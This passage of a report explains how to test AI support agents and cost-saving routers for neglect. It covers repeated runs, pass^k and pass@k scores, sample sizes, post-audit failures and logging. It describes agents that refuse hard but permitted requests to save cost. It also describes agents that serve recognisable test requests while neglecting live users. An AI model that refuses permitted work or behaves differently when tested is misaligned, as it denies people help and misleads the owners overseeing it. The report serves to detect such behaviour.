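Bhatti and colleagues also changed the target during streams of 1,000 queries, either suddenly, gradually, in cycles or in a pattern of peak and off-peak hours. Floor satisfaction on RouterBench was then 77%, even though they report that accuracy overshot the target by 1.6–2.3%. On SPROUT it was between 82% and 86%, despite a reported overshoot of 4.3–5.2%. Part of the shortfall on RouterBench was unavoidable, because some targets rose to 92% or 95% and a perfect router, which always picks the best model for the query, would reach only 91.4%. That doesn't explain the SPROUT result, because a perfect router would reach 98.6%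 there.

These results may not carry over to current systems, because RouterBench's models include older ones such as Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and Claude-2. All three researchers work for Quantiphi, the company behind the router, so an independent test would be valuable. A wrong answer is also different from a refusal. PROTEUS always passes the query to some model and saves money by choosing cheaper ones, so the experiment isn't evidence that routers turn people away.

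### Running each request several times

A test for neglect has to estimate the chance of help separately for each request:

1. Collect requests of every type, including the rare ones, and have someone other than the agent assign the types.
2. Submit each request several times, each time in a fresh session.
3. Divide the number of successes by the number of runs to get the request's service rate.
4. Sort the requests by service rate and read the ones with the lowest rates.

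A fresh session prevents one run from affecting the next. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a test environment for business-support agents that restores the company's records and opens a separate set of tools before each attempt. At the desk, the tester should also change the account and the time of arrival between runs. Otherwise, if the agent stores one draw per account, a medium request will seem to get help always or never. The tester can check whether the agent stores its draws by repeating some requests under one account in a separate test.

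An attempt must count as a success only if the agent solved the problem. After each conversation, Thinkingbox compares the company's records with what they should contain, and it fails the agent if a change is missing or unwanted. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes, so a tester who read only the final message would have counted some of them as successes.

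At the desk, the even policy gives every request a service rate of 0.8, while the cheapest policy's rates of 1, 2/3 and 0 only average 0.8. The variance of the rates, which is their average squared distance from 0.8, is zero under the even policy. Under the cheapest policy it is

$$0.6\,(1-0.8)^2 + 0.3\,\big(\tfrac{2}{3}-0.8\big)^2 + 0.1\,(0-0.8)^2 \approx 0.093$$

and more than two thirds of that comes from the hard requests.

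If the tester runs each request only once and ignores its type, the two policies look the same. A single outcome, recorded as 1 or 0, has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under either policy. Under the even policy, all of this variance comes from the agent's random draws. Under the cheapest policy, 0.093 comes from differences between requests and the other 0.067 from the draws for medium requests. The tester can separate these two parts by running each request several times.

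The measured rates will vary somewhat even if all requests have the same chance. With eight runs per request, luck alone gives the even policy's measured rates a variance of 0.16/8 = 0.02. The tester can estimate this variance and subtract it from the total variance. For a request with a measured rate of $\hat p$ over $n$ runs, the estimate is $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$, and the tester averages it over all requests.

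A small variance doesn't rule out neglect. If an agent always helps 99% of people and never helps the other 1%, the variance is only about 0.01, so the tester has to read the requests with the lowest success rates. Under the even policy, about 1% of requests would succeed three times or fewer in eight runs by bad luck, but only about three in a million would fail all eight. A request that fails eight times in a row needs an explanation, although its true service rate could still be as high as 31%. The tester should run it again, because selecting the worst results also selects for bad luck. If it fails another 22 times, the rate is unlikely to be above 10%.

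### Two reliability scores that disagree

Testers often summarize repeated runs in a single score, and the choice of score can reverse the ranking of the desk's two policies:

| Result of eight runs per request | Even policy | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average service rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Variance of service rates between requests | 0 | 0.093 |
| Chance that all eight runs succeed | 0.17 | 0.61 |
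| Chance that at least one run succeeds | Nearly 1 | 0.90 |

The cheapest policy scores much higher on the chance that all eight runs succeed, because simple requests always succeed and make up 60% of the total. If $\theta$ is a request's service rate, the score is the average of $\theta^8$, which rises as the rates become more unequal around the same average. An agent that serves 80% of requests on average can score at most 0.8, which it reaches by always serving the same four fifths of requests and never serving the rest.

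The chance of at least one success tends the other way, because a request the agent never serves can't contribute to it. Under the cheapest policy, a tenth of requests fail eight times in a row, and these are the hard ones. If every request had the same 80% chance of success, almost none would fail all eight times.

The all-success score is called pass^k, where $k$ is the number of runs. Li and colleagues credit it to τ-bench (2024), a benchmark by Yao and colleagues in which agents talk to simulated customers and must follow a company's policy. The at-least-one score is pass@k, which Chen and colleagues used in 2021 to evaluate programs written by language models. That score suits a programmer who can generate several programs and keep one that works. At the desk, pass@k is useful for finding neglect, but it exaggerates how good the service is because someone who needs help usually can't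 start the conversation over eight times.

A tester who has made $n$ runs of a request, with $c$ successes, can estimate its pass^k in two ways:

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \left(\frac{c}{n}\right)^{k}$$

The estimate on the left is correct on average but is zero whenever there are fewer than $k$ successes. The estimate on the right tends to be too high, but Li and colleagues chose it because it still distinguishes between models on difficult tasks. Counting the requests that never succeeded is a simpler way to find neglect.

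Repeated runs of one request are also easy to confuse with requests from different people. *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent with eight successes in ten attempts at a task, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. The estimate is very rough, since nine successes would have given 20% and seven would have given zero. More importantly, it describes eight attempts at the same task. At the desk, the chance that the next eight people all get help is 0.8⁸, or 17%, under both policies. The chance that one randomly chosen request succeeds on all eight attempts is 17% under the even policy but 61% under the cheapest.

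### Repeated runs of real agents

Li and colleagues ran each of 507 business-support tasks 20 times, in areas such as retail, car insurance and staff IT support. Two of the models had nearly the same average but very different patterns of failure:

| Model | Average success | Tasks it always passed | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks it never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
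| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra failed all 20 runs on 29% of the tasks, and Kimi-K3 did so on 6%. A customer who can try again would therefore do better with Kimi-K3, but a customer with an ordinary problem and only one chance would do slightly better with Astra. These failures differ from the desk's refusals because the models were trying to finish every task and were not rewarded for turning people away. A task that a model failed 20 times could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%.

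Averages also hid differences between types of task. Claude Opus 4.6's overall average pass rate was 32.09%, but it passed 68.62% of attempts at retail tasks and 8.30% of attempts at car-insurance tasks.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, grouped into "go", "divert" and "stop" tiers, and gave them three attempts at each task. On the "divert" tier, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 (the share of tasks passed on all three attempts) of zero, and the highest was 0.111. On the "stop" tier, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equaled its pass@3 (the share passed at least once), so it passed each task either on all three attempts or on none.

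An agent can be consistent and still neglect people. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures "outcome consistency", or whether an agent keeps succeeding or keeps failing when it repeats a task, and warns that inconsistent approvals and denials erode trust. But an agent that refuses every hard request is perfectly consistent on those requests, so the owner should read any consistency score together with the service rate.

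*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) also provides direct evidence that refusals can change between runs. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at different temperatures, which control how random the output is. A judging model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts did not get the same label every time.

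The changes were concentrated in certain kinds of request. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of the copyright prompts had fewer than 16 of 20 labels in agreement, while none of the self-harm prompts did. Larsen assigned these categories afterwards by keyword, and 292 prompts matched none of them.

Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the changes, but between 5% and 12% of prompts still got different labels. Some of the differences came from the judge. For one model, 154 prompts produced identical text in all five runs at zero temperature, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of them. A tester who uses a language model to decide whether the agent helped should therefore have it label some answers more than once.

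Larsen found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common label over 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, three runs for 95.1% and ten runs for 97.8%. These figures don't show how many runs the desk needs, because the most common result for a medium request is "served" even though a third of attempts fail. The study also used harmful prompts, which a model ought to refuse, and models much smaller than the current leading ones. It still shows that one run isn't enough to establish how an agent treats a request, and that tests should use the same temperature as the live service.

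### How many requests to test

A tester who sees no refusals among 20 hard requests can't conclude that the agent never refuses them. If an event has probability $p$, the chance that it never happens in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After $n$ trials without a refusal, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the refusal rate is at most about $3/n$, or 15% for 20 requests.

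The next table shows how many requests of a type the agent must serve without a refusal to support a given limit, and how much ordinary traffic contains that many requests on average.

| Limit on refusals | Requests of the type | Traffic needed if the type is 10% of requests | Traffic needed if the type is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 140 | 1,400 |
| 5% | 59 | 590 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 | 29,900 |

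Showing with 95% confidence that an agent refuses at most 5% of requests takes 59 test requests if it refuses none of them, and 93 if it refuses one. For rare types, collecting past requests or writing realistic new ones is much faster than waiting for requests to arrive.

The number of different requests matters, not the number of runs. If the agent serves the same ten hard requests 30 times each, the tester has strong evidence about those ten but has seen only ten examples of the type, so the bound for other hard requests is close to 3/10. The same reasoning applies to groups nobody has thought to name. If 1% of requests are of a kind the agent never serves, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing them all. The tester needs about 300 different requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

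A tester can find the requests an agent never serves by running every request once and repeating only the failures, because a request that is never served always fails the first time. With 1,000 requests in the desk's usual mix, about 200 fail the first time under either policy. Running those seven more times brings the total to about 2,400 runs, compared with 8,000 if every request were run eight times. Under the even policy, nearly all of the 200 succeed at least once in the repeats. Under the cheapest policy, the 100 hard requests fail every time. This shortcut can miss a request with a low but positive chance of service if it succeeds on the first run.

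### Routers that passed an audit and then failed

An agent that minimizes cost will stay as close to its floor as it can, so it is likely to pass a test by luck. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens by simulating an owner who audits a set of routers and deploys the cheapest one that passes. The routers could decline to answer a query at no cost, as at the desk.

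Each router had to satisfy a "contract" with two parts. Its average loss on the queries it answered could not exceed 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it had to answer at least 40% or 60% of all queries. These limits combine to give six contracts. Hu and colleagues used stored results for 19 families of tasks from RouterBench and randomly divided each family's data in 20 different ways. In each division, they used a fifth of the data to build the routers, a fifth to audit them and three fifths to represent new traffic.

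In 91.82% of cases, at least one router passed and the owner deployed the cheapest of those that passed. In 32.22% of those deployments, the router broke its contract on the new queries. The router answered too few queries but kept within the limit on loss in 16.64% of all cases, broke only the limit on loss in 10.83%, and broke both terms in 2.15%. The violations averaged 3.15 percentage points, and half of them were below 1.94.

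The more routers an owner audits, the more likely it is that at least one passes by luck. Suppose a router's true service share is 78%, below a floor of 80%. In an audit of 200 requests, it has about a 28% chance of reaching 80% anyway. If the owner audits five such routers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%.

Hu and colleagues compared several rules for deciding what to deploy:

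| Rule | Cases with a deployment | Broken contracts among deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest router that passes the audit | 91.82% | 32.22% |
| Router chosen on separate data, then audited | 63.00% | 21.08% |
| Router passes with 5 points to spare | 87.72% | 7.25% |
| Router passes with 10 points to spare | 86.32% | 1.78% |
| MARC-P | 85.79% | 0.73% |

MARC-P is the paper's own method. It resamples the audit data to estimate how far off each router's results might be, and requires even the pessimistic estimates to meet both limits with 5 points to spare. Among the routers that qualify and cost at most 25% more than the cheapest qualifying one, it picks the one with the largest margin. It replaced the cheapest passing router in 77.11% of cases and deployed nothing in 14.21%.

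The routers MARC-P chose were more expensive. When the aim was to minimize average cost, they cost 0.00107 units per query, compared with 0.00044 for the cheapest passing routers, although the two rules didn't deploy in exactly the same cases. A simple margin of 10 points gave almost as good results and would be easier for most owners to apply.

A larger audit also helped. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues increased the audit from 10% to 40% of the data. MARC-P then deployed a router in 86.58% of cases, up from 83.55%, and the share of all cases that ended in a broken contract fell from 1.34% to 0.42%.

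Routers trained on the query text had the same problem. The cheapest passing router broke its contract in 334 of 983 deployments, and the router MARC-P selected did so in 31 of 828.

All of these results come from stored benchmark answers, and 12 of the 19 task families come from one collection of exam-style questions. Live traffic also changes over time, which random divisions of the same data can't reproduce. The contract covers only the average share of queries answered. Because the RouterBench routers were deterministic, a router that declined a query would decline it every time. Hu and colleagues warn that passing a statistical threshold doesn't ensure fairness across groups of users. At the desk, a 10-point margin would raise the target to 90%, which the agent could still meet without serving any hard requests.

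### When the test gives the wrong answer

Wrong type labels can make complete neglect look like a low chance of help. Suppose a tester has 50 requests labelled "hard", but ten of them are really simple. An agent that serves only simple requests will serve those ten and refuse the other 40, so the measured rate for hard requests is 20%. Repeated runs would show that the same ten requests always succeed and the other 40 never do, which doesn't fit a 20% chance for each. The tester can then look for what the 40 failures have in common, such as the language, the product or the length of the message. Any pattern found this way needs confirming with new requests, because a long enough search will find some pattern in any set of failures.

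People who give up before the agent makes a decision may not appear in the results. A tester who sends requests directly to the agent's software will miss a form or menu that drives people away, so at least some tests should start where a customer would. Simulated customers may also be too patient. Li and colleagues instructed a language model to play a cooperative customer, and they acknowledge that it doesn't imitate people who stop cooperating after repeated failures. Suppose the desk's agent asks five questions before helping with a hard request, and a fifth of the remaining people leave at each question. Only about a third would reach the end, but a test with a patient simulated customer would record that everyone was helped.

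Simulated customers can also cause failures by making things up. Two judging models checked 19,390 of their replies and flagged 6.33% as containing unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they examined, so the true rate is probably lower. A tester should still read some of the failed conversations before attributing the failures to the agent.

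The hardest problem is that an agent may behave differently during tests, even if it doesn't understand that it is being tested. If test requests come from new accounts, or repeat the same words many times, training can produce a policy that treats requests with those features differently. If one request in 100 is a test and the agent serves all the tests but follows the lowest-cost policy for everyone else, the average cost rises only from 120 to 121.3 per 100 requests.

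The tester can make tests harder for the agent to recognize by mixing test requests into live traffic, using accounts with a normal history and rewording each request between runs. The agent may still be able to tell the difference, so the owner should also compare service rates in tests with those in the live log for each type of request. If hard requests succeed 80% of the time in tests and almost never in live traffic, the owner should trust the live figure.

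### What to log and when to stop refusals

For each request, recorded before the agent acts on it, the log needs:

- the original message, and a type that somebody other than the agent has assigned;
- a customer identifier and a link to any earlier attempts at the same problem;
- the agent's decision, the reason it gave, and any random draw it used;
- the version of the agent and its settings;
- whether the problem was solved, according to a later check or the customer.

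With these records, the owner can calculate the service rate for each type and list everyone who has asked more than once without getting help. The owner should also compare the number of logged requests with the number of people who opened the form or called, since a growing gap means more people are leaving before their requests are logged.

Before launch, any request that fails all eight runs should go through the extra runs described above. If it still never succeeds, the agent shouldn't be allowed to refuse requests of that kind. Every new version of the agent needs the same test, and so does an existing version when the mix of requests changes.

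After launch, a simple alarm can quickly catch complete neglect of one type of request. Suppose hard requests have a floor of 80%, and the alarm goes off after five refusals of hard requests in a row. An agent that serves each hard request with probability 0.8 has about a 2.5% chance of triggering the alarm within 100 hard requests. An agent that never serves them triggers it at the fifth hard request, after about 50 requests of all types. False alarms become more common with many types, but each one requires only some extra checking.

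The owner should also send a person's second refusal for the same problem to a member of staff. Under the cheapest policy with fresh draws, if everyone asks again after a first refusal, then out of every 100 requests staff would receive all ten hard ones and about three medium ones. This doesn't help people who give up after one refusal, so staff also need to review a random sample of first refusals.

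When an alarm goes off, the owner should stop the agent from refusing that type of request and send those requests to staff. Shutting down the whole agent would also take help away from people with simple requests. If staff can't handle the extra work, the owner has to use a queue, a lottery or priority by need. The owner should let the agent refuse such requests again only after it passes a new test on requests it hasn't seen. The owner should also use the log to contact the people the agent has already refused, because many of them won't write in again.
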